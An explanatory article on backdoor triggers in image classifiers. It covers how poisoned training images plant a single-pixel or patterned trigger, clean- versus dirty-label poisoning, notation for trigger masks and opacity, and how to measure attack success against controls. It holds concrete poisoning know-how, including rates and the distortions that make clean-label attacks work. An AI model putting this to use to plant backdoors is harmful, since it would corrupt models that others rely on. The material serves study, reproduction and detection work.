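# Single-pixel and pixel-pattern backdoor triggers in image classifiers, and how to describe, detect and record them

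## Backdoor triggers and the terms used to describe them

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that makes the model give an answer an attacker chose in advance whenever an image carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The model still classifies ordinary images correctly. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a small checkerboard in a corner of the picture, or one bright pixel. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first attack of this kind. The literature has grown quickly since then, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences alone.

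Much of the early work used handwritten digits. The MNIST dataset holds greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels, with about 6,000 training images and 1,000 test images of each digit. In *BadNets*, a longer journal version of the 2017 paper, Gu, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on these images with a backdoor that made it label a 1 as a 5 whenever the bottom-right pixel was bright. The backdoor worked on nearly every 1 they tried.

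### How a classifier learns a second rule

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable weights. A digit classifier, for example, takes the 784 brightness values of an image and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. Its prediction is the digit with the highest probability. During training, a program repeatedly runs labelled images through the model, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs stray from the labels) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Nobody specifies what a 5 looks like, so the model can learn to use any feature that predicts the labels, including one supplied by an attacker.

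To plant the example backdoor, the attacker copies some training images of 1s, sets the bottom-right pixel of each copy to white, labels the copies "5" and adds these poisoned images to the training set. The training data now contain thousands of upright strokes labelled "1" and several hundred near-identical strokes labelled "5". Only the corner pixel separates the two groups, so the network has to rely on it to tell them apart, as Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) point out in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give a reason why a small number of poisoned images can have such a large effect. The usual training method makes larger corrections for images that the model currently gets wrong, and the model initially gets an upright stroke labelled "5" very wrong.

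Gu and colleagues illustrate the backdoor with two networks side by side. One reads the digit, the other detects only the bright pixel, and a final step overrides the first network whenever the second detects the pixel. An attacker could not deliver this design, because the customer specifies the number and size of the layers and would notice the extra parts. The attacker has to fit the same behaviour into the weights of the ordinary network, and experiments by Gu and colleagues showed that this is possible.

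Poisoning the training data is the most studied way to insert a backdoor, but an attacker with more access can also alter the training code or edit the weights of a trained model. In those cases the training set may contain no poisoned images.

Ordinary validation misses the second rule because no validation image contains the trigger. Before accepting a model, a customer checks that it reaches an agreed accuracy on held-out images with known labels. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the bottom-right corner, where the trigger pixel sits, is dark in the unmarked digit images, so adding more of these images to the validation set would not help. Validation images with the pixel switched on would expose the backdoor, but the customer would have to know which pixel to switch on.

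### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A changed pixel can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Someone who finds that one bright pixel makes a classifier label 1s as 5s cannot tell from that alone whether the pixel is a backdoor trigger or part of an adversarial example.

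Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own attack introduces the fault on purpose. To make an adversarial sticker for a stop sign, an attacker has to search for a pattern that fools the existing network. A backdoor attacker chooses the sticker first (Gu and colleagues used a yellow Post-it note) and then trains the network to respond to it. However, according to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test data.

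*BadNets* formally defines a backdoored model as one whose answer on a triggered image differs from the answer an honestly trained model would give on that image. A practical check is to put the same bright pixel on the same 1s and run them through a classifier trained on data of known origin. If that classifier still labels them as 1s, the problem is specific to the suspect model.

An experiment can establish a trigger's effect, but a claim that somebody planted it needs evidence about how the model was made. If a dirty scanner had left a bright speck in the corner of several hundred mislabelled images, a model trained on them would learn much the same rule without an attacker. NIST reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

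### Changed and unchanged labels

In the digit example, the attacker relabelled the marked 1s as 5s. This is changed-label poisoning, which most papers call dirty-label. A person looking through the training set can see the evidence, because pictures of 1s are labelled "5".

Turner and colleagues tested how easily an inspector would find such images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted examples and used it to compute the loss of every image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned images had a high loss, as expected for mislabelled images. A person who inspected the 300 or so images with the highest loss would find about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with an expected 0.6 in a random 300.

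Unchanged-label poisoning (also called clean-label or label-consistent poisoning) removes that evidence. The attacker marks only images that already belong to the target class, so an inspector sees a 5 labelled "5" with, at most, an odd speck in the corner. This attack is harder to make work because a model can recognise a 5 by its shape without relying on the pixel. When Turner and colleagues only stamped correctly labelled images, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, its success rate passed 50% for only one class. The attack worked when they first distorted the stamped images slightly, which made shape a less reliable guide than the mark.

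Barni and colleagues used a faint brightness ramp across the whole digit image and needed no distortion, but the attack's success rate depended heavily on how many images they marked. With 4 as the target, the rate was 23% when they marked 20% of the training 4s and 67% when they marked 30%.

The distinction matters when recording a trigger because it affects what the training data show about the attack. If the attacker changed the labels, a poisoned example shows both the original class and the target class, such as a picture of a 1 labelled 5. With unchanged labels, every poisoned image is a 5, and only tests on a trained model can show which other digits the mark will affect. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated the vast majority of defences only against changed-label attacks, so a detector's good results may be little evidence of how well it detects unchanged-label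 attacks.

### The basic terms

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the vocabulary now in general use. A backdoor is still often called a "trojan", and a trigger a "backdoor pattern" or "backdoor signal". *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, separates static triggers, which are the same on every image, from dynamic ones, which vary with the image. A single bright pixel at a fixed position and a fixed pattern of pixels are both static triggers.

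The table shows how the main terms apply to the digit classifier. It uses invented counts for an example in which an attacker adds 600 poisoned copies of 1s to 60,000 clean training images.

| Term | Meaning | In the digit example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The change to an input image that makes the backdoored model give the attacker's answer | The bottom-right pixel goes from black to white |
| Source class | A true class whose images the model gets wrong when they carry the trigger | 1 |
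| Target class | The class the model gives to triggered images | 5 |
| Poisoning rate | The share of poisoned images in a stated set | 600 of 60,600 training images, or 0.99% |
| Attack success rate | The share of triggered test images from the source classes that the model assigns to the target class | 990 of 1,000 stamped 1s, or 99% |
| Clean accuracy | The model's accuracy on images without the trigger | 9,950 of 10,000 unmarked test images, or 99.5% |

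Two of these terms cause trouble, because papers compute them over different sets of images.

Authors use different denominators for the poisoning rate. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on a training-time defence, divides by the total number of clean and poisoned images, which gives the 0.99% above. Dividing by the original 60,000 gives 1%. The difference is negligible here, but it grows as the attacker adds more poisoned images. If the attacker adds one poisoned copy of every original image, the rate is 50% of the combined set or 100% of the original set.

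Barni and colleagues report the poisoned share as a percentage of the target class alone. Their 30% of one digit is about 1,800 images, or 3% of the whole training set. They conclude that poisoning without changing labels needs a much larger share than the 1 to 4% that suffices with changed labels. If the 1 to 4% is a share of a whole training set, most of the gap disappears, since 20 to 40% of one digit in ten is 2 to 4% of the whole set.

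The attack success rate depends on which test images are stamped with the trigger. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, so their rate is P(f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t), where f is the model, T stamps the trigger on image x, y is the true class and t is the target. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses the same condition. The formula that Abbasi and colleagues print does not exclude these images. Taken literally, it counts every 5 correctly classified as a 5 as a successful attack when the target is 5, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on the digit test set.

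Even with the target class left out, the attack success rate can mislead when the backdoor affects only one digit. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of each digit, and the bright pixel turns 990 of the 1s into 5s but has no effect on any other digit. Stamping only the 1s gives a success rate of 99%. Stamping everything except the 5s gives 990 of 9,000, or 11%. Stamping the entire test set gives roughly 20%, about half of it from genuine 5s. A reader who sees only "attack success rate: 11%" would probably conclude that the backdoor barely works.

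### Who writes the description

Even a trigger made of a single bright pixel needs a written description, so that another person can put the same mark on the same kind of image and get the same wrong answer. They can also use the description to test other models for the same backdoor.

Four kinds of people may write a description of a trigger. The builder of a test set, who plants a backdoor to study it or try out a detector, has the easiest task. They chose the trigger and the labels, so they only have to measure the effect. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows how much the builder controls. It uses a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner, a fixed target class, poisoning rates of 5, 10 and 20%, and a fixed random seed. It also uses a clean test set, a second set of images from the other classes stamped with the trigger, and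 a baseline model trained on unmodified data.

An auditor of training data has the images and their labels but may not have a model. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* states the usual assumption that the auditor knows neither the trigger nor whether the data contain one. An auditor who finds the poisoned images can read the trigger's exact pixel and value from the stored files, and count the images to get the poisoning rate. Nobody can measure the attack success rate until a model has been trained on the data. Finding the images is the hard part, and NIST notes that cleaning methods do better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large fraction of the set. Few researchers study this situation. Methods applied before training, together with hybrids that span several stages, make up less than 5% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

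Nearly 60% of those defences are designed for the third person, the auditor of a finished model, who may have downloaded it from a public repository. This auditor usually has the weights and can use them to search for a small change that makes the model assign images to one class. The change found may differ from the mark the attacker used. The auditor can easily measure its effect by stamping it on clean images, if any are available. Abad and colleagues treat a clean set as a standard assumption in the field, but a downloaded model does not always come with one. Without the training data, the auditor cannot determine the poisoning rate. Some auditors cannot see the weights either and can only submit images and read the model's outputs, which Abad and colleagues call black-box access.

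The operator of a deployed system sees the incoming images and the model's answers, often with little time to examine either. Operators who rent the model as a service may have only black-box access. Unlike the two auditors, however, an operator has a chance to catch the trigger in use on a real submitted image. Operators rarely know the true class, so if the log shows a 5, a person has to look at the image to see that it was a 1. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics for tracing an attack detected at this stage back to the training images behind it, but an operator who did not train the model would first have to get the training set from whoever did.

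## Describing the trigger, from one pixel to a patterned stamp

The description "a bright pixel in the corner" is too vague to reproduce a trigger from, because it doesn't specify which pixel to change, how bright to make it, or what to do if the pixel is already bright. One formula covers most triggers in the literature, and its parts serve as a checklist for describing a trigger.

### The stamping formula

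Let x be a clean image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The triggered image x' is

x' = (1 − m)x + m[(1 − a)x + a·t]

with the calculation done separately for each pixel. The mask m is an array the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel the trigger changes and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern t holds the trigger's own pixel values. (In the formula for the attack success rate, t stood for the target class.) The opacity a runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly the pattern covers the image underneath.

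Where the mask is 0, the second term disappears and the pixel keeps its old value. Where the mask is 1, the first term disappears and the pixel becomes (1 − a)x + a·t, a weighted average of image and pattern. At an opacity of 1, the pattern replaces the pixel. At 0.2, a white pattern raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.2 and a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.6.

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula of this kind, with the mask values reversed, for four triggers. The pattern can be constant, drawn at random, or dependent on the image.

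That last option matters because some triggers add to a pixel's value instead of replacing it. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, write these as x' = clip(x + u), where u is a fixed array of positive or negative changes and "clip" sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The stamping formula gives the same result if a is 1 and t is clip(x + u). Because t then depends on the image, a description of an additive trigger should state u, which is the same for every image.

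Setting a black pixel to 0.8 and adding 0.8 to it both give 0.8, so replacement and addition look identical on a black background. On a mid-grey pixel, replacement still gives 0.8, but addition gives 1 after clipping. The corner of an MNIST digit is always dark, so people working with those images don't need to know which operation the attacker used unless they move the trigger to colour photographs.

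The table shows the settings for each type of trigger.

| Trigger | Mask m | Pattern t | Opacity a |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 at one position | One value | 1 |
| A few pixels | 1 at each listed position | One value per pixel | 1 |
| Solid square, fixed place | 1 inside the square | One colour | 1 |
| Solid square, random place | 1 inside the square, redrawn for each image | One colour | 1 |
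| Small checkerboard | 1 inside the stamp | Alternating light and dark | 1 |
| Polygon on an object | 1 inside the polygon, which moves with the object | One colour | 1 |
| Blended pattern over the whole image | 1 everywhere | The pattern | Below 1 |
| Added pattern over the whole image | 1 wherever u is not 0 | clip(x + u) | 1 |
| Photo filter | 1 everywhere | The filtered image | 1 |

### Triggers that cover part of the image

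A description of a single-pixel trigger on a greyscale image needs the pixel's row, column and new value, the image size, and whether counting starts from 0 or 1. In the digit example, the trigger sets row 27, column 27 of a 28 by 28 image to 1, counting from 0. The same pixel is row 28, column 28 when counting from 1. Gu and colleagues describe their trigger as a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, which could mean the last pixel or one close to it. Such a small difference in position can matter. When Xiang and colleagues trained a model with a pattern at a fixed place and then shifted the pattern by one row or column, the attack became much weaker.

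The coordinates also depend on the version of the image. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* (2020) is a collection of 1,104 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, for testing detectors. Its example images are 256 by 256 pixels, but the classifiers take 224 by 224, so the user first crops 16 pixels from every side. The crop moves a pixel at row 20, column 20 of the file to row 4, column 4 of the model's input, and it removes any pixel at row 10.

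Each pixel in a colour image has separate values for red, green and blue, so the attacker must also choose which to change. The few-pixel triggers in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) change only one of these channels at each chosen pixel, raising some values and lowering others. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) includes a four-pixel trigger of this kind, with positions, channels and signs that are drawn at random once and then reused in every poisoned image. "Four random pixels" therefore describes how the attacker made the trigger, but a reader who wants to reproduce it needs a row, a column, a channel and a signed change for each pixel, or 16 numbers in all.

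A regular shape takes fewer numbers to describe than scattered pixels. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested two nine-pixel triggers in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. One was a 3 by 3 square, and the other was nine pixels at independent random positions. The position of one corner and a side length are enough to specify the square, while the scattered pixels need nine pairs of coordinates.

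For a solid square, the description should give the position of one corner, the side length, the colour and the opacity. Truong and colleagues used a black square with sides of 22 pixels, placed 22 pixels from the top and left edges. On their 224 by 224 flower photographs, it covers 484 pixels, just under 1% of the image. They also used CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The square extends to 44 pixels from the top and left edges, so it cannot fit in these images. To repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment, a reader also needs to know how the images were enlarged or the square rescaled.

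Squares can also be faint. *L-RED* (2020), a paper on detecting backdoors in finished models, uses a 2 by 2 square that raises each pixel by 50/255 in a single colour channel. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so 50/255 means 50 steps. A trigger description can give the change as a fraction or in steps, as long as the scale is clear.

Truong and colleagues also placed their black square at random, so the mask differs for each image while the square stays the same. A reader can make new triggered images of the same kind from the side length, the colour and the rule for choosing a position (for example, every position at which the whole square fits, with equal probability). To recreate the exact images in an experiment, the reader also needs the list of positions or the random seed that produced them.

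Describing a small checkerboard stamp requires the same numbers as describing a fixed square, plus the cell width, the two colours and the colour of the top-left cell. Without the top-left colour, two people could follow the same description and produce patterns with the colours swapped.

#### Polygons and objects

NIST's coloured polygons are harder to describe because they sit on the traffic sign like a sticker. Each has between 3 and 12 sides and a random colour. The sign's place, size and angle vary between images and the polygon moves with it, so a list of pixel coordinates would describe the trigger in only one image. The description has to give the polygon's shape, colour and position relative to the sign. An image file is the easiest way to convey the shape, and NIST supplies one with each model that has a polygon trigger.

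NIST gives the size of these triggers as 2 to 25% of "image area". The sign may fill as little as 20% of the background, so a polygon pasted on a sign that small could not cover 25% of the full picture. The percentage probably refers to the image of the sign before it goes onto the background. Readers have to work this out for themselves when a description gives only a percentage.

Some triggers have no placement rule. Xiang and colleagues pasted a tennis ball into a photograph of a chihuahua, choosing its position by eye so that it would look natural. Reproducing such images requires the picture of the ball and a separate mask for each photograph.

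### Patterns that cover the whole image

The patterns in this group change many pixels slightly. Several are checkerboards, though "checkerboard" does not always mean the same thing.

One pattern in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* brightens exactly one of every two neighbouring pixels by 2/255, so half the pixels change. A second pattern in that paper brightens only the pixels whose row and column are both even, by 3/255, so a quarter of the pixels change. *L-RED* also uses a pattern that changes one pixel in every 2 by 2 window, but by 2/255. The rule for choosing pixels, the size of the change, the affected channels and the starting pixel completely specify each of these patterns.

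In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) change every pixel. To the pixel at row u and column v, counting from 0, they add a fixed strength multiplied by (−1)^(u+v), then clip the result. The multiplier is +1 when u + v is even and −1 when it is odd, so the top-left pixel becomes brighter, the pixels beside and below it become darker, and the pattern alternates across the image. The change is the same in all three colour channels. The strength is 10/255 for three of their datasets and 16/255 for the fourth.

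Yang and colleagues chose a checkerboard because neighbouring pixels in natural photographs usually have similar brightness. They built a simple mathematical model of this smoothness and looked for the pattern of limited strength that would stand out most from ordinary variation between images. Under the model, a pattern scores higher the more each pixel differs from those above, below, left and right of it. Only a checkerboard and its light-dark inverse make all of these differences as large as possible. The derivation needs no training images or trained model, whereas earlier researchers who used checkerboards picked them by hand. The proof concerns the model of natural images, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish which pattern works best in a trained classifier.

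Any description of this trigger should give the pattern's strength in both training and testing, because Yang and colleagues sometimes apply it more strongly at test time, for instance at 15/255 after training at 10/255. The description should also mention clipping. On the black background of a digit, half the pixels rise by 10/255, but the other half are already at 0 and cannot fall. Yang's pattern would then look like a brighter version of the older kind of checkerboard.

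#### Dispersed, sine and low-variance patterns

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, build their pattern from a small array whose entries are randomly +m or −m, where m is the strength of the change, not the mask. They enlarge each entry into a block of pixels, mirror the result, and add it to the middle of the image, leaving a margin untouched. They then clip the pixel values to the range 0 to 255. On that scale, m is 10 for MNIST, 4 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for traffic-sign images of 224 by 224 pixels.

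A margin given as a single number can easily be misread. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues give a margin of 4 and a trigger size of 576 pixels. A 576-pixel trigger is a 24 by 24 pattern, which leaves 4 pixels in total across each dimension, or 2 on each side. But their formula for the image height counts the margin once for each side, so a reader who followed it would leave 4 pixels on every side and build a 20 by 20 pattern.

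The random signs matter even more, because a reader who knows every other setting still needs them to reproduce the exact trigger rather than another of the same type. On MNIST, each sign fills a 4-by-4 block of pixels and its mirror image, 32 pixels in total, so 18 signs determine the entire pattern. Wang and colleagues draw these signs with a generator designed to be unpredictable.

Truong and colleagues instead blended their whole-image patterns into the photograph. Their sine trigger consists of soft vertical stripes. In column j, the pattern's value is 0.4 sin(0.05πj) in all three channels, and the opacity is 0.1. The wave repeats every 40 columns, so a 224-pixel image contains between five and six waves and a 32-pixel image contains less than one. The formula, opacity, image width and pixel scale together determine the trigger.

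Blending also darkens the whole photograph by a tenth. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the change to a pixel is 0.04 sin(0.05πj) − 0.1x, where the first term produces the stripes and the second produces the darkening. On a white pixel, the darkening is more than twice as large as the stripes, so adding the stripes without blending them would give a visibly different image. On a black pixel, the formula can give values down to −0.04, so the description should also specify whether to clip them.

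The low-variance trigger has no short formula. Truong and colleagues made it with principal component analysis, which breaks images down into component patterns and ranks them by how much of a dataset's variation each accounts for. They took an image from outside the training set, kept only its low-ranking components, and converted those back into a picture, which they blended in at an opacity of 0.5. Recreating the picture would take the same training data, outside image and cut-off between components. Storing the finished pattern is much easier, and for a 224 by 224 colour image it takes 150,528 numbers.

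They chose the opacities of 0.1 and 0.5 by eye, as the highest values before the change became completely apparent. The two triggers are therefore roughly equally visible, even though one opacity is five times the other.

#### Photo filters

The other trigger type in the NIST collection is an Instagram-style filter, such as a sepia tone. The stamping formula isn't useful for filters. It holds if the mask is 1 everywhere, the opacity is 1 and the pattern is "the filtered image", but any change to any image could be described that way. The result of adding a checkerboard also depends on the image, but a single array u describes the whole trigger. No single array can describe a filter, because the change to each pixel depends on its original colour.

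A filter description has to identify the program that applies the filter, including its version and settings, because a filter with the same name in another program may produce different colours. NIST lists five filters by their names in its software: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster.

### Comparing the size of triggers

One pixel is 0.128% of a 28 by 28 image and 0.002% of a 224 by 224 image. These percentages describe how little of the picture the trigger covers, but they leave out how much the pixel changes. Researchers commonly use four measures of size, each with a name from mathematics:

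- the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm)
- the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs (L1)
- the Euclidean size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2)
- the largest change to any one pixel (L-infinity)

The table applies them to three triggers on a greyscale digit. In the first two, the pixels go from black to white. In the third, every pixel becomes brighter by 2/255.

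| Trigger | Changed pixels | Summed change | Euclidean size | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pixels | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole 28 by 28 image, by 2/255 | 784 | 6.15 | 0.22 | 0.008 |

The faint shift of the whole image is the largest trigger by the first two measures and the smallest by the other two. No single measure can rank triggers by size, because each gives a different weight to how many pixels change and how much they change.

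The ranking can also depend on the number of pixels in the image. On a 224 by 224 greyscale image, the same shift of 2/255 has a Euclidean size of 1.76, while the single-pixel change still has a size of 1. The shift is now larger than the single-pixel change instead of much smaller, although it changes each pixel by the same amount as before.

Xiang and colleagues observe that researchers limit the number of changed pixels when an additive trigger alters one or a few pixels, but limit the Euclidean size or the largest change when the pattern covers the whole image. These limits make sense within each kind of trigger but make results hard to compare across kinds. A larger Euclidean size also does not necessarily mean a more effective trigger. According to *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, a pattern over the whole image can work at a smaller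 Euclidean size than a pattern of a few pixels.

Even the count can be ambiguous. Turning one black pixel white in a colour image changes three stored values, and the Euclidean size of the change is 1.73. Pang and colleagues use the same symbol for trigger size in two ways. A trigger of nine pixels has size 3 in one comparison, where the symbol gives the side of a square, and size 9 in another, where it gives the number of pixels.

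Some researchers instead measure how similar an image looks with and without the trigger. Wang and colleagues use SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. They put one trigger on ten digits, and the score ranged from 0.947 for a 4 to 0.993 for several others. The score depends on the image as well as the trigger, so authors who report it should say which images it covers.

### Conflicting masks and opacities

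The same symbol can have opposite meanings in different papers. In the stamping formula above, a mask value of 1 marks a changed pixel and an opacity of 1 gives a solid trigger. Truong and colleagues instead use a mask value of 1 for pixels that the trigger leaves unchanged. They call their blending number "transparency", but it behaves as an opacity, since their solid black square has a value of 1.

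Pang and colleagues also call the number transparency, and in their experiments it must be a true transparency, with 0 for a solid trigger. Under their printed formula, which has the same meanings as Truong's, a value of 0 would leave the image unchanged. But their single-pixel triggers worked at a value of 0. They also report that most attacks weaken sharply when the value rises above 0.6, and they treat a reduction from 0.8 to 0 as a way to make a trigger stronger.

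Their mask values appear to be reversed as well. They give the sum of the mask for a 3 by 3 trigger as 9, which is correct if 1 marks a changed pixel. In their printed formula, 1 marks an unchanged pixel, so the sum for a 32 by 32 image would be 1,015.

This affects anyone trying to reproduce the results, because many of the tests use a value of 0.8. With a white pattern on a black pixel, the printed formula gives a brightness of 0.8, whereas a transparency of 0.8 gives 0.2. A reader who trusted the formula would build a trigger four times as bright as the one in the experiment. The software adds to the confusion because the "mark_alpha" parameter in its image package, trojanvision, is more likely an opacity than a transparency. The parameter defaults to 1.0, and the default white square would be invisible if that meant full transparency.

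*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) uses another convention, in which a mask value of 1 marks a changed pixel and the formula multiplies the pattern by alpha without mixing in any of the original image. The paper describes a trigger with a small alpha as imperceptible, which is true on a black background. On a pale photograph, however, a white square with a small alpha would appear nearly black.

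| Source | Mask value 1 means | Effect of alpha | Value for a solid trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Pixel left alone | Opacity | 1 |
| Pang and colleagues, printed formula | Pixel left alone | Opacity | 1 |
| Pang and colleagues, experiments | Pixel changed | Transparency | 0 |
| *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* | Pixel changed | Brightness of the pattern | 1 |
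| Xiang and colleagues | Pixel changed | No separate alpha | Mask value of 1 |

Xiang and colleagues have no separate alpha because their mask can set the trigger's strength as well as its position. They mention a faint watermark whose mask contains a very small number in place of 1. A reader who expects only zeros and ones may round that number to 0 and lose the watermark.

An author can make clear how a trigger's strength is applied by giving the result for two example pixels, one black and one mid-grey. Suppose a white trigger has a strength of 0.2. Blending, scaling the pattern and adding to the image all turn a black pixel into 0.2, so readers need the mid-grey pixel to distinguish them. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.6 with blending, 0.2 with scaling and 0.7 with addition.

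## Measuring what the trigger does

A tester who has a precise description of the trigger can stamp it on new images and count how often the model gives the attacker's answer. The tester also needs to run the model on the same images without the trigger, because classifiers make mistakes on unmarked images too, and to run an untampered model on the stamped images, because a bright pixel may confuse that model as well.

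### The test and its controls

The tester first measures clean accuracy on held-out images, which the model did not see during training. Without this step, the attack success rate can be misleading, because a broken model that labelled every image as a 5 would score 100% if 5 were the target label. The tester should also record accuracy for each class, since a model can fail completely on one digit and still score about 90% overall.

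Normal clean accuracy is not evidence against a backdoor. Truong and colleagues trained 180 models, covering four triggers, three network designs and every possible target class in two datasets. The choice of trigger greatly affected the attack success rate but had very little effect on clean accuracy.

Next, the tester stamps the trigger on held-out images from the source class and counts how many the model assigns to the target class. In the invented digit example, the model labels 990 of 1,000 stamped 1s as 5s, a rate of 99%. A test with only 100 images could give the same percentage, but it would be weaker evidence. A confidence interval makes the difference visible. The Wilson interval suits rates close to 0 or 100%, and its two ends are

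[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of stamped images and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Stamped 1s labelled 5 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6 to 99.8% |
| 990 of 1,000 | 99% | 98.2 to 99.5% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96.3 to 100% |

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the upper end of the first interval at 101%.

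These intervals only account for chance in the choice of test images. A second model trained on the same poisoned data may learn the backdoor less well. Pang and colleagues therefore trained ten models for each setting, tested each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, and averaged the results. An average of 90% could mean that all ten models scored 90%, or that nine scored 100% and one never learned the backdoor, so it helps to report each model's rate as well.

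Two controls test whether the corner pixel itself is responsible. The first runs the same stamped images through a model trained without the backdoor, ideally with the same architecture, training settings and clean data. The second brightens a different pixel by the same amount. The table gives invented results for a clear case.

| Change to 1,000 held-out 1s | Suspect model answers 5 | Honest model answers 5 |
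|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom-right pixel set to white | 990 | 1 |
| Another dark pixel set to white | 2 | 2 |

If the suspect model responded to a bright pixel anywhere, it would still have a backdoor, but a description that gave only the corner position would be too narrow. Testing one other position is not enough to settle this, so the tester should try the neighbouring pixels and several distant ones. Each pixel must be dark beforehand, because setting a white pixel to white changes nothing.

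Comparison with a clean model matters more for larger triggers, which can hide part of the object. In one of the traffic-sign tests by Gu and colleagues, adding a yellow square to the signs reduced a clean model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the square caused some errors even without a backdoor.

#### Counting images from the target class

If the target class is 5 and genuine 5s count as successes, a trigger that does nothing scores 10% when 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are 5s. This common mistake inflates low rates the most. If r is the true rate on the other nine digits, the reported rate is 0.9r + 0.1, assuming the model still recognises every stamped 5. A true rate of 98.9% is then reported as 99%, and a true rate of 10% as 19%. The size of the error also depends on the number of classes. On the five types of flower that Truong and colleagues used, a useless trigger would score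 between about 17 and 24%, depending on the target. With 1,000 equally common classes, it would score 0.1%. Truong and colleagues leave the target class out of their test set because they want to measure how well the trigger changes predictions, and the model should already assign images from the target class to that class.

Counting every wrong answer as a successful attack is a separate mistake. If the model labels a stamped 1 as a 7 when the attacker chose a different label, the error shows that the pixel did some damage, but the attack didn't succeed.

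### The BadNets digit experiment

The digit experiment by Gu and colleagues is still the clearest demonstration of a single-pixel trigger. They used a standard small network with two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. The network reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean MNIST digits. They tested two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom-right corner.

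Planting some of the backdoors required changing the step size or the number of images per training step to get the training error to settle. Someone who repeats the experiment with default settings may therefore fail to plant the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

Checking that the corner pixel is always dark in unmarked digits rules out accidental triggers. If some clean test images already had a bright pixel there, the backdoor would fire on them and lower the clean accuracy. A tester can do the check by finding the highest value at that position across all the clean images.

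#### Results for one-to-one and all-to-all attacks

Gu and colleagues first trained 90 single-pixel models, one for each pair of different source and target digits. Their error on clean images ranged from 0.45 to 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the honestly trained model. The worst of the 90 misclassified about 17 more of the 10,000 test images than the honestly trained model, which a customer would probably not notice.

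An answer to a triggered image counted as an error if it differed from the attacker's label, so a low error means a successful attack. The highest error in the 90 attacks was 0.09%, when the source was 1 and the target was 5, which is an attack success rate of 99.91%. MNIST has 1,135 test images of 1s, so the figure matches a single failure. With one failure in 1,135, the 95% interval for the success rate is 99.5 to 99.98%, which is too wide to rank this attack below the other 89.

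They also trained an all-to-all model, in which the pixel makes the network output the next digit up. This is harder because the network has to recognise the digit as well as the pixel. If it misclassifies a 9 with the pixel added as a 4, for example, it will probably output 5 instead of the attacker's intended 0. The average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones. The two figures are close, which suggests that most of the failures came from digits the network could not recognise even without the pixel.

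#### Poisoning rate and filters

Gu and colleagues then poisoned 10, 33 and 50% of the training set. As the share of poisoned images rose, the error on clean images increased and the error on triggered images fell, but both error rates stayed between roughly 0.5 and 1.1%. If the poisoning percentages refer to the enlarged training set, as their wording suggests, 50% means one stamped copy for every original image. All three percentages are high by later standards, and the experiment does not show how few poisoned images would be enough.

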